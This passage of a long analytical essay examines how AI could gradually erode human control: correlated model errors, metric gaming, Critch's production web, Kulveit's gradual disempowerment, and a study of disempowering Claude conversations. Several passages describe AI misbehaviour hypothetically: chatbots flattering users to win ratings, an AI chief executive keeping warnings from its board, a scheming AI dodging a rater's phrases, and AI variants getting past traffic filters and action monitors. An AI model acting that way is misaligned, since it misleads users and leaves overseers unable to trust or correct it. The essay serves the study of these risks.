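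- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. This sounds alarming, but when something unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave every event its true probability would have perfectly correlated errors.

The mathematics of shared errors is simple. If N systems each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

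(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding systems shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using seven language models that made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The part of each decision that a simple response to mispricing couldn't explain had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.010. At that level of correlation, ten models together would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. Pairs of more capable models were also more correlated, although seven models are a small sample.

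Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market where the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. Next, the researchers gave every model commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

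The setup makes this outcome likely, because each market contained copies of one model and all of them read the same false commentary telling them to trade on the lower value. Still, it is a good illustration of a market that works better with similar agents until they are all wrong about the same thing. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design for managing investments in which 21 of the AI agents construct portfolios. It similarly warns that if its agents share a base model, what looks like diversification could turn out to be "a single hidden bet".

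These studies only partly establish that AI creates the same exposure as the banks did. Different brands of model are not independent, and better models may be even less independent. But wrong exam answers are everyday errors, and the danger in finance came from rare, severe failures that everyday results didn't reveal. We don't know whether models that agree on wrong exam answers would also break down together in a crisis. Low correlation in normal times wouldn't rule that out, as investors learned in 1998. For a cascade of automation failures like the one Christiano fears, the systems would also have to depend on each other, so that one breakdown caused the next.

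### Are there warning signs?

One could object that sudden collapses rarely come without warning, and in principle the fishery's collapse does give warning. After a small shock, the stock returns to its resting level at the rate √(1 − 4h), where h is the catch rate, so its recovery time is 1/√(1 − 4h). That time rises from 1.25 units at a catch rate of 0.09 to 2.5 at 0.21, 5 at 0.24 and 50 at 0.2499. A biologist who tracked how quickly the stock recovered from bad seasons could tell that a collapse was coming, even though catches had never been better.

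*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews methods based on this effect, called critical slowing down. When a system recovers slowly, each measurement is more like the last, and the effects of shocks accumulate, so the swings get larger. Both changes can show up in ordinary monitoring data.

However, the signs appear only when a system approaches the edge gradually and stays near its resting level. At a catch rate of 0.24, the stock rests at 0.6 and can't recover from below 0.4, so a disease that killed slightly more than a third of the fish would cause a collapse before competition pushed the catch past its limit. If the catch rate jumped from 0.21 to 0.26 in one season, there would also be no time to measure a slower recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which recovery speeds up before a collapse, and they warn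 that the usual signals can precede changes that aren't catastrophic. Even when a warning is correct, people can't tell from it when the collapse will come.

Early warning signals have a discouraging record in real ecosystems. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. Only four of the eighteen records showed the kind of transition that the theory describes. Most signals predicted those transitions no better than chance, even though the researchers processed the data in whatever way favored the signals most. Combining several species helped a little, while a machine learning model did poorly. Some of the records covered as little as nine years, so better data might give better results.

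AI companies collect far more data than lake biologists, and they could measure how long their services take to recover from small outages. Those measurements might help if society were drifting towards a tipping point, but they wouldn't reveal a hidden tail risk. The fund in our example has the same 5% chance of ruin in its tenth year as in its first, and until the year it fails, its returns are smooth and its recovery doesn't slow. Similarly, a fault shared by many copies of one AI model would have no effect until certain conditions arose, and then it would make every copy fail.

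### Who is in charge afterwards

None of these collapses needed a plan. No fishing crew planned to exhaust the stock, and the cheating bacteria died along with the cooperators they had exploited. So even if an AI-driven collapse happened in a week, its speed wouldn't show that an AI system had been waiting for a chance to cause it.

The aftermath of the collapse is a better clue. In Bostrom's story, the AI strikes when it expects to end up in control, whereas an unplanned collapse has no intended winner. Power might go to a government with working radios, a company with spare parts, or AI systems that happened to keep running, or nobody might hold it for a long time. Some of these outcomes would still leave humans in control, though of a much poorer world. The bank failures of 2008 were sudden and did enormous damage, but governments were still there to rescue the banks. A collapse would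 permanently end human control only if people were unable to rebuild, or if whatever was still running could operate without them.

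## Whether people would notice the harm

People would notice a sudden collapse, but they might not notice a slow loss of control. This could happen even if no system is hiding anything, because people overlook many things that nobody has hidden from them.

People can see a change without recognising that it is harmful, and those who do recognise the harm can fail to persuade the rest. Suppose an AI system starts recommending which building permits a town council should grant. The councillors overrule it in 30% of cases in the first year and in 1% ten years later. Anyone can see this in the public minutes, but it is harder to tell whether the change is harmful. The councillors may overrule the system less often because it has improved, or because they no longer understand the applications well enough to object. If some residents conclude that the town has lost control of its own planning,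 builders who now get their permits in a day may well disagree.

More facts won't always settle whether people have been harmed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible future in which people are numerous and prosperous, and perhaps still have formal authority, but have permanently lost any real influence. Deciding whether this has happened depends partly on value judgments, such as which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Two residents could read the same council minutes and disagree about whether they had lost real influence, without either making a factual mistake.

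### Getting what we can measure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* explains how competition could make this kind of disagreement worse. It starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure over a short time from those that are not. A political campaign can test hundreds of messages to learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn by trial and error whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to know that you have prevented crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

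Organisations already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search through many more strategies. At first, improving the measure also serves the goal. A police force can reduce reported crime by catching burglars, but later the easiest way to lower the number may be to discourage people from reporting crimes. In Christiano's story, the police end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, while companies profit by manipulating customers. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only make them think they are succeeding.

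For a while, people notice these problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so finding its flaws also requires trial and error, guided by another easily measured target.

In Christiano's scenario, many people sense that something has gone wrong and push for reform, but they have no clear idea what to change. Some countries slow down, then fall behind economically and militarily. Experts may never agree that things have gone wrong, and they have reasonable grounds to disagree. The AI systems' behavior looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying, and it's fair to ask whether their aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Better statistics might not help, because appearing prosperous is one of the things the system has become good at.

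Christiano's scenario is hypothetical, and he gives no estimate of how fast measures drift away from goals. Some measures have stayed close to their goals. Passenger deaths are easy to count and hard to fake, which is partly why competition between airlines didn't ruin their safety. We need a case with data to see what happens when the measure is weaker.

### Bad science without cheats

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes such a case. Universities want researchers who discover true things, but it's much easier to count their papers. The French research agency CNRS hired biologists who had published an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Journals also prefer results that support a new hypothesis. A laboratory that produces many such results does well, whether or not they are true. Its students take its methods to their own laboratories,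 and other researchers imitate it.

Smaldino and McElreath built a model of 100 competing laboratories. Each has a level of effort e, between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. Rigorous studies take longer, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Only 10% of new hypotheses are true. A study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W, and a study of a false one does so with probability

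α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

so less effort means more false positives. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W at 0.8, the formulas give the following results over 100 rounds:

| Effort | Studies | Published findings | True findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
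| 1 | 100 | 68 | 8.0 | 88% |

At the end of each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. A new one replaces it and copies the methods of the most successful laboratory in another random ten, with occasional small changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model 50 times, for a million rounds each. When they held W constant and started every laboratory at an effort of 75, effort fell and the share of false findings rose.

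Nobody in the model cheats or even adjusts their methods to get ahead. A laboratory that happens to be a little less careful publishes more, so others copy it. The careless laboratories also publish a slightly larger number of true findings than the careful ones, because they run more studies. Someone who counted discoveries would think science was flourishing, but readers can't tell which findings are true.

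In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories could expose false findings by repeating each other's studies. This slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. Conditions were very favourable for exposing false findings, since journals published every replication and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had been worth.

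This happens because laboratories copy the most successful of their peers, not the average ones. Suppose five of ten laboratories are careless, and each of the five has a 20% chance of escaping exposure and outperforming all the careful ones. There is then a 67% chance that at least one does so and the new laboratory copies its careless methods, even though those methods usually ruin the laboratories that use them.

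The evidence from real science concerns statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Studies with few participants cost less but have low power. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned about low power in 1962, and many researchers cited him. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, so a typical study would miss about three out of four. Power didn't improve over the five decades, and the year of publication accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in it.

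These figures don't test the model very directly. The model predicts that rigour will get worse, but statistical power stayed flat, and effort in the model covers much more than the number of participants. Some researchers may also have knowingly run small studies to help their careers, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that the evidence can't separate this from selection. Still, the figures show that a famous warning can have no measurable effect for decades.

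Researchers did eventually notice the harm. Anyone could calculate a study's power from its published details, and Cohen recognised the harm early, but wide agreement took about fifty more years. In April 2015, leading British scientists met to discuss the reliability of biomedical research, and one of them remarked that "Poor methods get results." By then, many prominent researchers thought that as much as half of the scientific literature might be wrong.

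Some false findings were easier to notice because they were absurd. Researchers using the standard methods of their fields found that a dead salmon's brain responded to emotional stimuli, and that students could foresee the output of a random number generator. Scientists can also repeat an experiment if they doubt the result, although by one estimate they do this for less than 1% of psychological research. But nobody can rerun the last twenty years of a country's history to find out whether it would have been better off with humans making the decisions.

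### Harms that add up

The laboratories had one problem, which a statistician could study in isolation, whereas AI may cause many smaller problems at once, each watched by different people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

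Her main example is set in 2040, when AI-generated propaganda and fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people no longer trust each other or their governments enough to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

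People in this story know about each problem but may miss the combined effect. Suppose that recovering from a blackout requires five things to work: emergency power, payments, communications, trustworthy news and a functioning government. If each has a 98% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all five work is 90%. If each chance drops to 87%, the combined chance drops to 50%. A bank regulator would see payments become somewhat less reliable, and a media regulator would see a similar decline in the news, but neither would see that the country's chance of recovering had nearly halved.

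Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive and accumulative risks need different monitoring. For decisive risks, she recommends centralised control of the most advanced AI projects, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She argues that researchers who study AI's social harms and those who study extinction currently use separate frameworks, so risks that fall between the two can build up unnoticed.

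One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that because the complexity is real, a model that includes it is more useful than a simpler one that omits it. That is a good reason to try monitoring the harms, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would work. She lists as an open question which early signals would show that a society is close to the threshold.

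Another version of the scenario does not end in collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues as writers who describe gradual scenarios, but people would experience the two scenarios quite differently. Kasirzadeh's ends in blackouts and war, which everyone would notice, but too late. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people lose their roles in the economy, culture and politics one after another, and the state may still run efficiently afterwards. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines how this could escape attention in the decades before 2049. Governments rush to help whichever industry is visibly collapsing, while people's share in economic decisions shrinks a little every year. Elections continue, and the winners approve what algorithms recommend.

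### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Until recently, there was almost no data on whether AI reduces people's control over their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each problem:

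- Reality distortion, for example if Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is persecuting them.
- Value judgment distortion, for example if a user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, for example if a user sends Claude's breakup message word for word.

One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". When the rating was moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to say that they regretted sending a message.

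| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

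In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received better ratings than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave worse ratings than average, so they seem to have recognised the harm afterwards. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, even though they could see everything Claude had told them.

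In the same sample, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it can't pinpoint why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also have become a smaller part of the sample.

The rates are rough estimates. The AI rater's score was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the rater could still make many errors on rare cases. Moderate potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the rater wrongly marked a tenth of such conversations as severe, about half of all the severe cases would be mistakes. Other problems could make the rates too low. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant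 conversations, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who becomes more dependent over months.

A more basic limit is that the conversation study measures individuals, whereas a catastrophe would involve whole institutions. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that control may pass to AI as a side effect of ordinary business decisions, such as its owners protecting their systems, improving them and acquiring more computing power for them. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. An engineer who hands her programming to Claude and is happy with the result would probably count as fully empowered in the study, and she may well be, since she still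 decides what to build. But if nobody at her company could understand the code after ten years, the company would have lost control of its software, even if none of the conversations had been worrying.

### Would better indicators keep working?

An optimist can reply that these are early attempts and that better indicators will follow. If selection produced the harm, no opponent is studying the indicators to defeat them. A scheming AI that learned how the conversation study worked could avoid the phrases the rater looks for, but a gradual social trend can't adapt in this way, so a good measure of it should keep working.

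Statistical power supports the optimist. Reviewers calculated it in much the same way for decades, and it remained informative throughout. But universities hired people for publishing papers, not for running high-powered studies, and the number of papers became a worse guide to good research. The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Smaldino and McElreath's model shows that selection can corrupt a number even when nobody is trying to.

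The Price equation tells us when that will happen. Suppose an indicator I is the sum of what we care about, T, and everything else that raises the score, G. If success is proportional to I and copying is perfect, the average of T changes in one round by

ΔT̄ = Cov(I, T)/Ī = (Var(T) + Cov(T, G))/Ī

The variance of T, the thing we care about, is never negative. So selection for a high score also improves T, unless the other ways to raise the score lower T enough to outweigh that variance.

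For example, imagine that two chatbots each have half of the market. One earns 8 points from users for being helpful and none for flattery. The other earns 7 for being helpful and 3 for flattery. If each grows in proportion to its total rating, the flatterer's share rises to 56% after one round. The average rating rises from 9 to 9.11, while average helpfulness falls from 7.5 to 7.44. A company that watched only the ratings would conclude that chatbots were improving.

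Something like this could happen to real chatbots, because developers often train them on what users prefer, and users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea by writing 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generating 32 replies to each, and using a model of human preferences to select among them. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial, but this is some evidence that the pressure is weaker than one would expect from the ratings. It's only partly reassuring, because the preference model was supposed to reward helpful and honest replies, yet it didn't discourage disempowering ones.

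The optimist's answer therefore works best for indicators that don't affect anyone's success. But people usually collect indicators in order to act on them. If a regulator fined companies for every conversation that an AI rater flagged, chatbots whose harmful conversations the rater missed would spread, like the weeds that looked like rice. Regulators could reduce this problem by having people investigate a random sample of conversations in depth and by changing the test often. They could also use one measure to decide on fines and another to track the overall trend.

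People can also test some kinds of control directly. Christiano imagines military leaders whose automated forces ignore an order one day, although nothing had seemed wrong until then. A government could find out sooner whether its agencies can still depart from their AI systems' recommendations by regularly telling them to do so. Our town council could do the same by deciding one month's permits without the system. This could reveal that the councillors can no longer decide permits themselves, which ten years of public minutes hadn't shown.

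## Whether the course could be corrected

To correct a course, people need a way to change it and the will to accept the drawbacks of changing. If the town council tries a month without its permit system and does badly, it has learned something useful, but it is as dependent on the system as before. To become less dependent, it still has to hire planners and accept slow decisions while they learn the job. Builders will complain, and the next town will go on issuing permits in a day.

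Selection's lack of foresight helps with the first of these. Unlike a scheming AI, which may anticipate attempts to contain it, selection can't produce defenses against a response that people are still planning, even if they plan it years ahead.

### Two drugs at once

Doctors use this advantage when they treat tuberculosis or HIV with several drugs at the same time. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria (10⁹), and one cell in 10⁸ happens to have a mutation that protects it from drug A. About ten cells will then survive drug A, because 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10. Suppose the same is true of drug B. If the two mutations occur independently, the expected number of cells that resist both drugs is

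10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

A doctor could treat ten million such patients and expect to come across one doubly resistant cell.

The doctor loses this advantage by giving the drugs one after the other. Drug A kills all but ten cells. If those ten multiply back to a billion, the whole population resists A, and about ten of them will also resist B. The cells that resist both drugs survive when the doctor switches to B, and neither drug can treat the infection they start.

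Resistance to B gives a cell no advantage while the patient is taking only A, so selection can't build up a reserve of B-resistant cells before the patient starts B. Elster's limit applies again, but here it protects the patient, because the doctor knows about both drugs from the start.

AI developers could use safeguards in the same way. Suppose one AI variant in a thousand can get past a filter on its internet traffic, and one in a thousand can hide from a program that monitors its actions. If the two abilities are unrelated, a million variants will include about a thousand that beat the filter, a thousand that beat the monitor and only one that beats both. But if the developer starts with the filter and adds the monitor only after filter-beating variants have taken over, about a thousand in a million will beat both.

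All of this assumes that the two kinds of resistance are independent, and in bacteria they often aren't. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how bacteria can copy resistance genes that quite different lineages have already evolved, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. If one cell in 10¹⁰ picked up DNA that protected it from both drugs, the expected number of doubly resistant cells would be 0.1, a million times higher than before.

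Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could do something similar. In their example, a language model predicts what it will need to replicate and survive, then finds code that meets those needs and adds it to itself. A system that can do this has foresight, so the people trying to control it no longer have the advantage that doctors have over bacteria.

### When half a measure is worse

Treatment can also fail if one of the drugs doesn't reach every part of the body. Suppose drug B misses 1% of the bacteria, perhaps because they are inside an abscess. Those ten million cells face only drug A, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them resists it. Its descendants can multiply in the abscess, and by the time there are 10⁸ of them, about one will resist B as well. Double resistance can then evolve one step at a time, as it would if the drugs were given in sequence, even though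 the patient took both together.

This is roughly why Müller and his co-authors want complete human control over AI reproduction. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* summarizes their reasoning as a claim that partial measures won't work, because evolution will exploit any weakness in the controls.

"Any weakness" seems too strong, because evolution can exploit a weakness only if some variant happens to find it, and a smaller population produces fewer variants. Suppose one unauthorised copy in 10⁸ can survive the controls. If imperfect controls have kept the number of copies below a million from the beginning, there is at most about a 1% chance that such a copy exists. If people let the number reach a billion and then apply the same controls, about ten copies will survive and replace the rest. A partial measure is therefore much more useful for keeping a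 population small than for shrinking a large one.

That makes early action valuable, but without a test like the one Rana and Singh propose, regulators may not know when to act and may wait until the population is already large.

People can also see a danger coming and still do nothing. Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, compare evolvable AI to COVID-19. They say that every conceivable route for a new disease to pass from animals to people was known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. If they are right, people lacked the will to act more than they lacked knowledge.

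### Processes that outlast their participants

Competition can weaken the will to correct a course even when most of those involved would like to change it. Critch calls this sort of trap a "robust agent-agnostic process". His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. It also makes little difference who leads, because the group still arrives at the same place.

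Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch develop the idea, explains it in terms of markets. He argues that roles such as producer and consumer, and the presence or absence of monopolies, unions or captured regulators, help explain why a process like this ends badly more than any particular company's actions do.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several versions of a story about the production web, Critch's network of automated companies. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or fall behind. When people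 ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The ending is the same each time because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat that brings a room back to the same temperature whichever window someone opens. Replacing a reckless company with a careful one changes little if another company can take over the reckless role.

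Suppose that regular meetings between a company's human board and its AI chief executive slow the company down, so that its size relative to its rivals falls 5% each year. After twenty years, its relative size will be only 36% of what it would have been without the meetings (0.95²⁰). If the law requires every company to hold the meetings, no company falls behind the others by holding them.

Critch therefore recommends giving individual AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside. He also recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and building better ways for companies and countries to cooperate. He thinks both kinds of intervention are probably necessary, and he adds that some robust processes are good for us, such as competition between regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

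Putting a human in charge of the last step may not be enough. In Critch's "flash war", two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation, and one country's detection system malfunctions. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically and everyone dies. Everyone also dies in the other version, where officials make the decision but rely on the faulty system to determine whether an attack is under way.

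In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano mainly asked how the shareholders come to lose so badly. Competition may explain why companies produce and invest as much as they can, but it doesn't explain what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI served its owners could automate as fast as any other and spend the profits on what the owners wanted. Its AI chief executive would also tell the board if farmland and drinking water were running out. If it kept quiet, Christiano would call that an ordinary failure to make an AI do what its owners want, and he would work on fixing it.

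He also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, in which wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is only about a third (10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69). Either way, a company or a country could be generous to humans for a very long time before it fell far behind its rivals.

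Critch answered that the loss of control happens through a series of reasonable decisions. The board cancels a few meetings with its AI chief executive because they make the company sluggish. The AI warns that it will understand the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but no one manages to arrange it. Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants was a textbook case of a misaligned AI.

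The researcher Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together make up roughly 40% of the world economy, and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. Powers like these are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest with them, these governments would know what was coming, and there would be few enough of them to strike a bargain. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom that ended in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI.

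Much of this disagreement is about how much keeping humans involved slows a company's growth. If it lowers annual growth by 5 percentage points, a careful company falls far behind its competitors. If it lowers annual growth by a tenth of a point, the company keeps 98% of its relative size after twenty years, and even weak regulation or slight customer loyalty could make up the difference. Nobody has measured this effect, and it probably varies a lot between industries, since a company that designs bridges can probably wait for a committee to decide, while a bank that trades in milliseconds can't.

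Christiano's and Shulman's arguments also depend on the warnings arriving. In the market for power-grid software, the company with reassuring summaries won contracts from its honest rival. If buyers choose AI advisers in the same way, the boards and governments in Shulman's argument may never hear that anything is wrong. This would still be a failure of individual AI systems, as Christiano says, but competition would be one of its causes.

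### Institutions that no longer need people

Even AI systems that served their owners perfectly might do little for most people, who don't own much. Most people influence companies and governments partly because those institutions need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this need, and with it much of people's power to correct other problems.

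They distinguish two ways institutions stay roughly in line with what people want. One is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is implicit and easy to overlook, because no one has ever seen a society without it. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Because ordinary people do most of the work and most of the buying, the economy has to produce much of what they want.

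States have depended on people in similar ways. Governments needed productive citizens for tax revenue, which gave them a reason to educate people. They also needed soldiers and police officers to put down protests, and those soldiers and officers could refuse. Kulveit and his co-authors contrast this with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources. These states can pay off the army and a small elite, and they have less reason to listen to everyone else. If most tax revenue came from AI companies and machines did the policing, every state could end up in that position.

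This also affects explicit controls such as strikes and voting. A strike works because the employer loses production. Once machines can do the work, people who walk out lose their wages without stopping production. Voting might last longer, but a government that ignored an election result would no longer have to worry about whether its police would obey.

Institutions that still serve people may not be able to protect them as others stop doing so. Kulveit and colleagues consider a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the economic problem at first, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it alone for support, just as it needs them less. Companies that profit from automation also have money to spend on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, so the damage can spread from the economy to politics and culture.

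Signs that the course needs correcting may appear late. In a simplified model from Kulveit and his co-authors, AI gradually takes over every task, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. While wages were rising, workers would have plenty of bargaining power but little reason to use it. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave fewer people able to do those jobs if society later decided to reverse the automation.

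*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption does need defending, because people's loss of influence could well disrupt AI's progress. Millions of people who had lost their incomes might elect governments that restricted AI, or sabotage data centres, while they still had the power to do so. Companies that sold to those people would also lose customers.

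The historical evidence also leaves room for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later. This fits their theory, but both countries also grew rich and depended heavily on democratic allies. Norway fits a simple version of the theory poorly, because it earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy with a generous welfare state. However, it was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions, if already strong, can survive the loss of the state's dependence on its citizens.

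Institutions also serve people who aren't useful to them. Rich countries spend large sums on pensioners and people too disabled to work. Someone who shares Kulveit's worry could reply that pensioners vote, and that their working children would object if the state abandoned them. We can't easily tell how much of this spending comes from compassion and how much from the power of people who work, since no country has ever had one without the other.

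Christiano's reply to Critch applies here too, but it is less reassuring. A perfectly loyal AI could give a retired nurse excellent advice on defending her pension, but a company could have a million equally loyal AIs advising it on how to cut its taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that aligning each AI with its user isn't enough, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their suggestions start with measurement, including AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

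### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic about correction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that we should think of AI as something like electricity, a powerful technology that people can adapt to and control. They describe this as the median outcome but don't put probabilities on it.

Their case rests largely on the difference between inventing something and using it. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to retrain staff, rearrange its work, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Those steps can go only as fast as people and organisations can change. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to happen "over decades". On catastrophic risk, he concludes that we have work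 to do but are on track.

If that is right, a society has many chances to notice a mistake and fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and to treat resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. For example, a hospital that keeps paper records and staff who can work from them is prepared for a computer failure, whether the cause is a hacker, a faulty update or a scheming AI.

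They oppose drastic measures based on the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI. Restricting AI to a few closely guarded companies, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Müller and his colleagues instead think uncertainty is a reason to centralise control now, because the worst outcome would be so bad.

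*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies, since the effects may speed up later. It still accepts that some of their policies may be right. It argues that slowing work on defences while adversaries improve their weapons would be especially dangerous because AI isn't normal.

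Slow diffusion doesn't clearly count against Kulveit's scenario, which is itself slow. Over decades, people would have more time to object, but hospitals and councils would also have more time to lose the ability to work without AI. The extra time helps only if people use it, and the fishing crews didn't change course during the years when catches were at a record high.

The two sides disagree more clearly about the advice in Narayanan's slides to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". If AI works like electricity, spreading it widely lets more people benefit from it and gives them more experience of its faults. But if people have influence because institutions need their work, faster diffusion could weaken that influence sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more human work to consist of supervising AI, so they don't expect people to become dispensable. Whether they're right depends on Critch's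 question of whether a company with human supervisors can keep up with one that has dismissed them.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how AI companies behave when safety conflicts with speed. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

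There is a reasonable argument for this change. If the most careful company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful may take the lead, and everyone could be worse off. But suppose five companies adopt the same rule and are all within a few weeks of each other. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all five think a pause is urgently needed. A rule like this requires caution only when competition is weak. This is very close to what Critch's boards do when they cancel their meetings.

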